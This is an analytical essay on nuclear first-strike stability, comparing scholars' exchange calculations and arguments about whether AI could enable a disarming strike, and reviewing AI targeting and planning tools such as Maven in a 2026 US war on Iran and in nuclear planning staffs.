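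That result depends on surprise. If Russian submarines are in port and missile trucks are in their garrisons, the attacker has a short list of stationary targets. Safranchuk (2006), a nuclear analyst in Moscow, reported Russian objections that the claim exaggerated how badly the country's arsenal and early-warning system had decayed. Early warning matters because it could let Russian commanders fire before the attack landed.

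In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles make it harder to protect a weapon by burying it in concrete, and better sensors make it harder to conceal one. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

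This argument holds only if attackers improve at finding weapons faster than defenders improve at hiding them, across the whole arsenal. One writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, instead expects Russian and Chinese forces to remain survivable enough that a pre-emptive attack would not meaningfully limit the damage to the United States, and wants Washington to stop targeting those forces.

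### Glaser and Fetter on China

In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016), two American academics, counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities, some 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. They assumed that American intelligence had located every silo in use. The table gives their estimates of the results of an American first strike on those silos.

| How the attack proceeds | Chance that no silo missile survives | Chance that at most one survives |
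|---|---|---|
| All the weapons go at once | 55 to 95 per cent | 90 per cent or more |
| The attacker sees which of its missiles fail and quickly launches replacements | 90 per cent or more | more than 99 per cent |

The wide range, from 55 to 95 per cent, comes from small differences in each silo's chance of surviving. If each of 20 silos has a 3 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker has a 54 per cent chance of destroying them all. If each has a 0.3 per cent chance, the figure is 94 per cent. It would take a great many realistic tests to tell those two cases apart. The number of targets matters as much. With 200 silos, the same two survival rates give the attacker a 0.2 per cent and a 55 per cent chance of destroying them all. China now has hundreds of missiles, so the silo estimate, which describes its 2016 force, can't be applied to the present one.

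The row on replacements, like one run of the Arsenal Exchange Model, measures the benefit of knowing which missiles have failed. At the pessimistic end of the range, quick replanning raises the chance of complete success from 55 to at least 90 per cent without any improvement in the weapons. This replanning is also fairly easy, because the attackers only have to notice that their own missiles have failed, not find out what happened to the enemy's.

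Glaser and Fetter's conclusion depended on the trucks, which they judged would probably survive if China sent them into the field with their warheads early in a crisis and hid them properly. But according to the reports they used, China kept its trucks in garrison and stored the warheads separately in peacetime. The same 25 missiles could therefore be very vulnerable or very hard to destroy, depending on when a Chinese leader ordered them into the field. An early order might persuade Washington that China was expecting nuclear war, while a late one might leave the trucks where an attacker could hit them.

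### How many survivors are too many

Because some missiles might get through, Glaser and Fetter also had to define a successful attack, and they chose a range of damage. At the low end, ten warheads hit ten cities. They thought the total damage might be far greater than that from the explosions alone if the economy, communications and government collapsed. At the high end, about 40 megatons would kill roughly a fifth of the American population. They thought that reducing damage above that level would not make the outcome of the war meaningfully better.

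They distinguished this from the amount of damage needed to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real leaders would consider it a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities. Glaser and Fetter thought that was probably right for a leader choosing between attack and peace. A leader who already expects a massive nuclear attack faces a different choice, the one that Kent's stability index measures.

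The political scientist Matthew Kroenig objected to drawing a threshold at all. In a letter published in Green, Long and colleagues (2017), he argued that any president would want to save as many people as possible, so every reduction in damage has value. Glaser and Fetter replied that a capability to limit damage costs a great deal and makes war more likely, by straining relations and giving both sides reasons to fire early. A force that cut the harm of a nuclear war by a fifth would reduce expected harm only if it raised the probability of war by less than a quarter, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody can measure that probability to within a quarter, and Kroenig and his critics were really disagreeing about its size.

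Brendan Green and Austin Long criticized the technical side of Glaser and Fetter's argument. They accused them of the "fallacy of the last move", which means stopping the analysis at the defender's countermeasure as though the attacker could not respond. They also doubted that a missile force could keep up perfect discipline through weeks of war. Crews have to refuel, rest and report to headquarters, and each of those activities may give them away. They added that a government may choose not to make its weapons survivable. Sending armed missiles into the countryside, or letting local commanders fire them, weakens the leaders' control, which authoritarian governments may value most.

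Glaser and Fetter accepted the point about the last move but thought it favoured neither side. They thought the important question was who would win a long competition, and noted that China was richer and more technologically advanced than the Soviet Union had been. That seems the right question, but no exchange model can answer it, because the modeller has to assume how many launchers the attacker can find, and that already assumes who wins the competition.

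### Wu on uncertain retaliation

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang supplied evidence for both camps. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a first strike on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured". This supports the view that a real nuclear power can be vulnerable to a disarming strike. In a talk summarised by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Wu explained why China had tolerated this vulnerability. Its leaders relied on the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using these weapons is unacceptable, and they put political control ahead of survivability. Green and Long suspected much the same.

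Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* nonetheless argues that China had a deterrent, based on "first strike uncertainty". A state need not be sure that it can retaliate, provided its enemy can't be confident of destroying its whole arsenal. The uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and Wu thought the level China required was very low. He and the American proponents of primacy can therefore agree on the calculations but disagree about deterrence, because they differ on how much doubt an attacker will accept.

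Nobody attacked China in 1984, 2000 or 2010, but this is limited evidence that a small risk of retaliation deters, because Moscow and Washington may have had no wish to attack. Wu was also more optimistic about the future. Given China's economic and technical capacity, he considered it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

### What planning adds in an invented case

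None of these calculations separates the contribution of planning from that of weapons and intelligence, but a hypothetical case can. Suppose a country has 200 launchers with one missile each. The attacker knows where all of them are and has 400 weapons, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher it is aimed at. If two weapons go to every launcher, each launcher has a 4 per cent chance of surviving, as in the earlier silo example, and eight survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.96 to the power of 200, which is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,500.

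Allocation software adds nothing in this case, because with identical weapons and targets an even split already gives the lowest expected number of survivors. It can help when the weapons differ. Suppose 200 of them have a 0.9 chance of success and the other 200 have a 0.7 chance. A careless plan that pairs good weapons with good and poor with poor leaves ten surviving launchers on average, while assigning one of each to every launcher leaves six. Destroying four more launchers is worthwhile, but a competent officer would find the better plan by hand.

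More or better weapons help somewhat more. With 600 weapons instead of 400, an average of 1.6 targets would survive, and the attacker would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 400 weapons that each had a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.8, an average of two would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 13 per cent. In both cases, an attacker that insisted on destroying every target would still probably fail.

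Fast reassessment greatly improves the attacker's result, at least on paper. The attacker fires one weapon at each launcher and learns at once, without error, which ones are still standing. On average, 40 survive. It then fires five weapons at each of those, which reduces the expected number of survivors to about 0.01. Allowing for the chance that many more launchers than average survive the first wave raises this to about 0.03, and the chance of destroying every launcher is then around 97 per cent. The attack still uses 400 weapons, and all the gain comes from not firing second shots at launchers that are already destroyed.

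The drawback is the pause between the two waves, when 40 launchers are intact and their owner knows that a nuclear war has begun. If half of them fire, the attacker receives 20 missiles, which is worse than the eight it would have faced after a single wave. Reassessment helps the attacker only if fewer than one in five of the surviving launchers fire during the pause. Software can shorten the pause by speeding up the analysis and the new orders, but the second wave still has to fly to its targets. The advantage of a second wave therefore depends on the victim's readiness. The attacker has time to look and fire again if the victim keeps its missiles unfuelled or its warheads in storage, but not if the victim can launch in a few minutes.

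Real assessment is also far from perfect. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, describes the American-led hunt for Iraqi missile launchers in 1991. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Iraq had only about 30, according to Glaser and Fetter, and the official survey afterwards could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Most of what the crews hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that resembled launchers. A staff that entered those reports into a replanning program would have concluded that the launchers were all destroyed and stopped firing.

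### Shared faults and hidden launchers

The calculations so far assume that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. But some faults affect every weapon together, such as an error in guidance software or a wrong assumption about how hardened the launchers are. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes all 400 weapons fail. That adds about ten to the expected number of survivors under either plan, because all 200 launchers survive one time in 20. This average is misleading, because with perfect reassessment the attacker would nearly always face no surviving launchers and occasionally face all 200.

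Launchers that the attacker never located survive any plan. If the country in the example has ten more of these, at least ten launchers will survive, however good the software is. The table shows the average number of missiles the victim could still fire as these complications are added.

| Plan with 400 weapons | Known launchers only | Plus a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault | Plus ten launchers nobody has located |
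|---|---|---|---|
| Two weapons at each launcher at once | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| One at each, perfect reassessment, no reply during the pause | 0.01 | 10 | 20 |
| One at each, perfect reassessment, half the remaining launchers fire during the pause | 20 | 29 | 39 |

Allocation contributes little to any of these figures. Reassessment can contribute a lot if the victim is slow, but hidden launchers and shared faults still keep the total well above zero. A planning tool needs a list of targets and a success rate for each weapon before it can start, so it works mainly on the part of the problem that is already closest to solved. The attack's two limits are launchers missing from the list and errors in those rates. A briefing that gave only the figure of 0.01 would hide both and create the false confidence that Shanahan warned about.

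Software can also introduce the same error across many targets. Human analysts who identify targets separately in several offices make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out or be noticed. If one recognition program labels every target, a single weakness, such as a tendency to mistake a certain kind of decoy for a real target, can affect the whole list. The program might be more accurate than the analysts on average and still make a disarming strike less certain to work.

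Loss considered whether AI that recognises objects in images would remove the limits on a disarming strike. Using a fictional North Korean case based on Lieber and Press, he accepted that it could help find and destroy mobile launchers. He thought the gains would be marginal because AI can't make policymakers certain that they have found everything. But he warned that in some situations a "good enough" strike might tempt a leader who believed an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, since that leader would only be trying to reduce the damage. He expected rivals to respond with countermeasures, some of which would reduce first-strike stability.

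### Pimpale's argument from cost

AI could affect a first strike through hardware as well as planning. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could build what an attacker needs. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach because its requirements are too expensive to meet on the necessary scale, not because any of them is physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware to a tenth. The leading country could then afford dense satellite coverage, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

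The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping an added weapon with the cost of the weapon itself. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so matching new missiles with interceptors is not worth the money. Building more interceptors would become rational if their price fell to $100,000. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

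His conclusion can still hold, because an attacker who strikes first needs interceptors only for the missiles that remain. Suppose that in the invented case an attacking weapon costs $1 million. For every $1 million missile the victim adds, the attacker needs two more weapons and, on average, 4 per cent of an interceptor, which together cost $2.4 million. If the attacker's costs fall to a tenth, it spends only $240,000, and the victim can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles of the same kind. This holds only if the attacker can locate each new missile.

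Pimpale's evidence makes a large saving plausible but doesn't establish a tenfold one. He looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, sales and administration 21 or 22 per cent, and the direct cost of what they sold 31 to 51 per cent. If AI removed all of the first two categories and nothing else, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. Cutting them to a tenth would also require removing between two-thirds and four-fifths of the direct cost, which includes welding, assembly and materials. He expects some of that reduction, because the price of purchased components includes a lot of engineering and testing. He also thinks savings would be larger for military products than for commercial ones, because paperwork makes up so much of the cost of military products.

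He also assumes that the lagging country's costs don't fall. That may hold for a country with no access to good AI. But a rival a year or two behind would get its own savings a year or two later, and the leader would have to design, build and deploy everything within that gap.

### The case that deterrence will hold

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a different conclusion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and podcasts on global problems, they accepted that AI could help an attacker with submarines, missile trucks, missile defence and command systems, but thought it would probably not undermine a major nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The attacker has to succeed in all four areas at nearly the same moment, and a single submarine that escapes may carry as many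 as 200 warheads.

Their main reason is that an attacker couldn't be certain of success. An attacker can't rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine, and testing malicious software on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubted that a president would accept this without question, let alone risk the country on it. Even a successful attack on the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

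They also think the defender can respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster, none of which needs advanced AI. This directly challenges Pimpale's ratio. He considers responses including more silos, submarines and missile trucks, sabotage of the leader's AI programme, and a treaty, but he doesn't work out the cost of decoys. Suppose a convincing decoy costs $50,000 and draws two weapons that now cost the attacker $100,000 each. The attacker then spends four times as much as the defender, even after its tenfold saving. If sensors can tell the decoys from the missiles, the ratio moves back towards Pimpale's.

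Pimpale's savings would pay for more weapons, more accurate weapons and more interceptors, all of which reduce the eight survivors in the invented case. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are mostly concerned with undiscovered launchers and unnoticed faults. Money can also buy better searches and more tests, but it can't buy a rehearsal of the whole attack, and an enemy can keep adding things to find. Their argument is stronger for a leader at peace, who would need near-certainty, than for Loss's frightened leader, who may settle for a strike that only reduces the number of warheads fired back. Winter-Levy acknowledged that this is a live debate and that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political judgement.

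Pimpale and Winter-Levy also differ on whether a leader would be willing to strike. Pimpale suggests that precise, low-yield weapons with little fallout could reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he says is well within the range of wars nations are willing to start. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, for ethical and political reasons as well as practical ones. A single case from the 1940s is weak evidence about what a future president would do. But Pimpale's lower estimate is for a strike that works, and a leader would also have to weigh the retaliation that would follow if it failed.

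They disagree less about timing than it first appears. Winter-Levy said that "windows of vulnerability" open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. He cited research suggesting that the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the 1960s to 1980s, when Moscow was slow to adapt, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani added that very rapid AI progress could change their whole assessment, though they expect military testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to slow things down even then.

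Pimpale and Winter-Levy both see danger in how states would try to preserve deterrence. Pimpale expects states to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and try to damage a rival's AI industry, even if they only fear losing their deterrent. Winter-Levy expects arms racing, and more accidents as crews drive missile trucks faster and leaders delegate the authority to fire. Pimpale also sees little hope for a treaty, because the leading country would give up an advantage and get nothing comparable in return.

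Winter-Levy also argued that other states would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could begin to respond, but might not notice a sudden improvement in how a rival processes intelligence it already collects. Reassessment software is an improvement of this kind, and against the slow victim in the invented case it helps the attacker more than 200 extra weapons would.

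## AI targeting and campaign planning in conventional wars

In conventional wars, militaries have already made heavy use of software that could help plan a disarming strike, most of all in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Staffs using it can propose and approve targets very quickly. There is much less public evidence on how often those targets were the right ones, and none on how a nuclear-armed opponent would react.

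### From detection to strike

Project Maven began as an effort to pick out objects in drone video. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts those detections on one map with satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. The data company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

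A strike can start when a computer vision model draws a box around a possible target in drone or satellite imagery. An analyst reviews the label. A user then selects the target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. None of the steps CSIS describes requires anyone to consider how the enemy would interpret the strike.

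Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This was slow and risked errors in copying coordinates, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice that a target looked odd.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, was added to Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them, and produce a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports. In the hypothetical case of 200 launchers, where damage reports were always right, this kind of fast reassessment gave the attacker its biggest gain. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report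 in which two unnamed people said the system had proposed hundreds of ranked targets, with coordinates, before the war.

Just before the bombing began, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. The company had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later said that depending on a single AI supplier had made it hard to switch. If a military staff changes models during a war, the new model may make different mistakes, so what officers have learned about when to distrust the old one may no longer apply.

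### Counting targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, ran for 38 days until a ceasefire on 8 April. Several target counts are public, including some relayed by the news outlets Al-Monitor (2026) and Rudaw.

| Count | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 American targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS | How many of them planners had chosen before the war |
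| 300 to 500 American targets a day after three weeks | CSIS estimate, in Al-Monitor | Whether software, aircraft, weapons or a shortage of good targets set the pace |
| Over 13,000 American targets in 38 days | White House, in Klare | How many the strikes destroyed, and what difference that made |
| Over 4,000 Israeli targets in roughly the same period | Israel, in Rudaw | How many of them the Americans also struck |

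CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier figure. Planners also had months to prepare for that day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate in May that the results were "the culmination of months of precise planning and decades of experience", according to Klein (2026), in *CENTCOM Chief Admiral Brad Cooper*. With that much time, they could have built a long list without Maven, although perhaps not one of 1,000 targets. The later pace of 300 to 500 a day is probably a better guide to what Maven adds once a war is under way, but there is no figure for the pace without Maven to compare it with.

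The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the military was at one point using about 20 billion tokens a day, which are the fragments of text that language models process. When the reporter asked what this use was producing, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to an official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Staff must find Maven useful, or their commanders must expect them to use it, but neither would show whether the strikes achieved anything.

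In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the most widely quoted measure of Maven's benefits. The reduction in staff is so large that some of it must be real. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war about 20 years earlier, so the difference also includes the effects of all other improvements in computers and communications since then.

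### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment reported by Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school, and it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Both accounts could be true if someone failed to update a record that a program then used. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

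An old record could just as easily fail to show that a bunker now houses a nuclear communications link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches several databases for protected sites near a proposed target. It always checks the American military's worldwide No Strike List, which can be out of date, and users choose the other databases, the search radius and the number of checks. A headquarters could add a list of nuclear-related sites in the same way, but that list would go out of date too.

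Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Nobody can check a nuclear plan this way. Lewis also said that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can repeat such errors faster.

### Running out of targets

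Fighting resumed around the Strait of Hormuz in July. After two weeks, Cooper recommended a halt because his forces had already struck most of the designated targets, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The remaining option was to return to major combat and attack the 20 per cent of targets identified during Epic Fury that the military had not yet struck. If the White House count is based on the same list of identified targets, that list held about 16,000.

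Trump paused the strikes, but the war did not end. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* shows that in early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, and that targeting systems don't address whether one leads to the other. He is right that the software can't judge this, but neither could the spreadsheets it replaced, and American forces have bombed their way through target lists before without winning. Maven's contribution may have been to help the military finish its list sooner.

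Israeli forces in Gaza also ran out of targets, but they used AI tools to generate more, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The investigation found that the army had used up a list of Hamas targets compiled over years and wanted to keep up the pace of strikes. Journalists and researchers have described two Israeli decision-support systems used in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. The army reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. Gaza shows why a staff's approval rules matter as much as its software, because if a commander wants a fixed number of strikes per day, a program that can always propose another target removes one of the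 reasons to stop.

For nuclear planners, the most interesting result from Iran would be how many of its mobile missile launchers survived. Some reports suggested that Iran had kept most of its launchers and pre-war missiles. Cooper told the Senate that the public assessments were "not accurate", but he declined to discuss the classified figures in detail. A reliable count would show how well American sensors and software find vehicles whose crews are trying to hide them. If most launchers survived 38 days of attack, that would support Horowitz's doubts about a disarming strike. If few survived, that would be worrying but not decisive, because an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power can't spend weeks looking for launchers.

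### Data problems and staff savings

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, look for other military work that software like Maven could speed up. They examine two cases, planning air strikes and supplying artillery ammunition. The tools they propose do not exist yet, so their savings are estimates.

American planners take 72 hours to prepare a day of air strikes. They choose targets, match them with weapons, and find aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling planes for each mission. The plan for one target affects the others, because a tanker that refuels one group of aircraft isn't available to another. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before the day begins, and changing dozens of targets after that is very hard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut the time needed to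 allocate and schedule aircraft from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including time for people to review the result. They compare the problem with the one that parcel companies solve every day, although military aircraft may also come under attack.

They found that the main obstacle is data about a military's own forces. In one example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two aircraft that can each carry two of them and two available pilots. The software still can't assign the mission, because only the squadron knows whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile. Much of this information is in spreadsheets and slides that each unit keeps separately.

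Scattered copies of the data can also cause dangerous mistakes. If one headquarters moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list and another keeps using an older copy, the second may bomb the site. A single shared database would remove that risk, but any error in it would reach everyone at once.

Ammunition limits how long a fast campaign can last, because artillery units that find targets more quickly also run out of shells more quickly. Units report their stocks and expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. An optimiser that relied on them could produce a plan that required ammunition the units did not have. In September 2026, Stanley raised a similar concern about the whole American military, asking whether its supply chains could support a conflict like Epic Fury for months or years. He said the Pentagon was very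 good at using data for tactical purposes, but not at connecting it to supply and procurement.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders may respond to staff savings by cutting too many people and too much time, including the people and time needed for difficult judgements. Twenty people can process as many targets as 2,000 did, but they can't know as much about those targets. Some of the officers that the software replaces might have been the ones who knew that a radar also served a nuclear warning system.

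### Planning whole campaigns

Maven mostly deals with individual targets and strikes. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired the American company Scale AI to build a prototype called Thunderforge to help plan whole campaigns. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that would read large amounts of planning material, draft operation plans and orders, play out the options in automated war games, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Thunderforge would combine Microsoft's language models, sensor software from the defence company Anduril, and Scale AI's "agents", which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

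The first users were to be the American headquarters for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, so a tool of this kind would mostly be used to plan for war against Russia or China. Its planned uses included allocating resources across a theatre of war. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* notes that the Pentagon did not disclose the contract's value. Both articles describe what the buyers hoped for before there were any results.

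A program that criticises plans could be good for stability. It could point out problems that staff officers, worried about their careers, may hesitate to raise with a general, such as a plan that will run out of fuel. It could also check every plan for targets that might support an opponent's nuclear forces, but only if someone instructed it to. The requirements that DefenseScoop lists don't mention escalation, though they do mention risks, which might include it.

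Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the Indo-Pacific headquarters, had already said in February 2025 that AI could also help detect whether China was using a large exercise as cover for military action. Soviet analysts faced a similar question during Able Archer in 1983. A program that can compare an exercise with many earlier ones might reassure a nervous staff that the new one is normal, but it could alarm them if the opponent changes its routine for an innocent reason.

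The US Air Force has gone further with campaign simulation. Its *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes a two-week war game with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. The game was the first operational use of WarMatrix, which links existing military models and data and uses AI to speed up analysis. People still planned the moves and judged the results, with help from physics-based simulations. They played more than six moves, each representing 24 hours of war.

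The Air Force says that WarMatrix is transparent and can be audited because it records decisions and the evidence behind them. RAND's modellers had similar hopes for Sam and Ivan, but their written rules became too complicated for users to follow. A record of each decision would help more than a list of rules, since an analyst could trace a surprising result back through the game. But the announcement comes from the Air Force's public affairs office and does not compare WarMatrix with an ordinary wargame. Six or seven simulated days is also a short time to find out whether a plan will leave a country short of weapons, given that the Iran war had already lasted about a month when the game ended.

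### What carries over to a war between nuclear powers

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so we cannot infer from this campaign whether a similar one against China or Russia would lead to nuclear retaliation. The kinds of targets involved are more informative. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Posen's warning about attacks on Soviet radars concerned sites like these. If one in 100 of an opponent's command posts also passed orders to its nuclear forces, a campaign like the one in Iran would strike 20 of them in 38 days, and the opponent would have to decide whether each strike was an accident.

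Some of the strikes might be deliberate. David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations in the early part of the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the high-value target in a war with China would be the commander of its strategic rocket forces. He expected this officer to be in a deeply buried command centre where harm to civilians was not an issue. Deptula was arguing that tools for protecting civilians would matter less in such a war, and he may be right on that narrow point. But China's rocket force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, so killing its commander could look like the start of a disarming attack. That would make the target one of the most dangerous in the country to strike, even though it would pass every check for nearby schools and hospitals.

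Deptula also expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, far more than in Iran. At that pace, few officers would have time to raise a concern that the software had not already flagged. However, a government can choose to approve targets more slowly. In the early stages of the Afghanistan war, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and in 2015 some targets in Syria took over 45 days to approve. Deptula thinks such rules are harmful and that they allowed the Taliban leader to escape. A government fighting a nuclear power could still keep rules like these for command posts, warning radars and missile units, and let staff move quickly on everything else. It would have to decide this before the war, because a commander under attack by those missile units would press for an exception.

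Shortages of weapons could make that pressure worse. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported in August that the war was draining American military stocks. According to Ynet, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had privately warned Trump in July that there might be too few interceptors to protect American forces and allies. A military that can't shoot down enough incoming missiles has a stronger reason to destroy them on the ground, and in a war with a nuclear power some of those missiles might carry nuclear warheads. Running out of conventional weapons could also force a losing nuclear power to choose between accepting defeat and escalating. The United States could pause its strikes on Iran without facing that choice.

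It is unclear how much of this shortage is due to software. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, an article by the Pakistani researcher Nimra Javed published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that the US Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk cruise missile production after the war. Javed accepts that there is no evidence that decision-support systems caused the higher demand, but argues that they could intensify it, because a military that finds more targets will want more weapons to hit them. That seems likely for conventional weapons, though planners could partly offset it by entering a minimum weapons reserve as a campaign constraint.

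Javed thinks the effect on nuclear forces will be strongest in countries with small arsenals, which will have to decide how many launchers and decoys are enough without knowing how well a rival's software can find them. She gives no example of a government that has already changed its forces for this reason. The Iran war gives such governments a reason to worry, since the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A former Israeli intelligence official told Rudaw that it took 60 seconds. A nuclear-armed leader who fears the same fate might authorise subordinates to launch nuclear weapons if the capital is destroyed, whether or not AI had much to do with Khamenei's death.

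The rest of the war supports a calmer conclusion. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping about nine months later. A government that studied the whole war might decide that a leadership can survive such an attack if it arranges the succession in advance. Depending on which account of Iran's launchers it believed, it might also decide that hidden launchers are worth the money. But governments don't always wait for all the evidence, and the number of surviving launchers isn't public, although the count of 13,000 targets is.

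Javed suggests that states agree not to use decision-support systems against strategic infrastructure. She admits that it would be hard to verify which software a staff had used, so she would base restraint on types of target and behaviour in a crisis as well as on algorithms. Other states could check a promise like that more easily, because a strike on a warning radar is visible whatever program recommended it, but they would discover a violation only after the strike.

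## What is on record about AI in nuclear planning staffs

American officers have described their use of AI against Iran in Senate testimony and interviews. Nuclear planning staffs work in much greater secrecy. The public record on them consists of a few remarks about what they do now, more about what commanders would like them to do, and many inferences outsiders have drawn from contracts and doctrine. These are not equally good evidence that AI already helps plan nuclear war, though it is easy to quote them as if they were.

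### What Strategic Command says its staff does now

The most direct evidence is a joint interview from June 2026 with Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, and General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* reports that both commands increasingly use AI and machine learning to speed up planning for routing and asset management. Reed gave the example of weather and sea states, where AI helps his staff predict when forces can move through an area more quickly, when they will be slowed, and when they need another route.

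The headline refers to war plans, but the examples are all about moving and supplying forces. Reed used the phrase "faster and sooner" about the transport options that his command sends to Correll, who can then develop his own options earlier. This matters for nuclear planning because a bomber may need tankers to reach its target, though scheduling a tanker is a very different task from choosing what the bomber will attack. Correll called global strike the obvious case in which he depends on Reed.

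Correll also said that AI lets his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than America's adversaries can. A commander has good reason to say this, since an opponent who thinks Strategic Command is quick and well informed may be easier to deter. But a foreign analyst who read only the headline would conclude that AI was already writing American nuclear war plans.

Correll was more careful about nuclear weapons themselves. He said his command would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used with them and would keep a human in the loop for decision-making. He was describing future policy, so his remarks don't show whether any nuclear planners use AI today.

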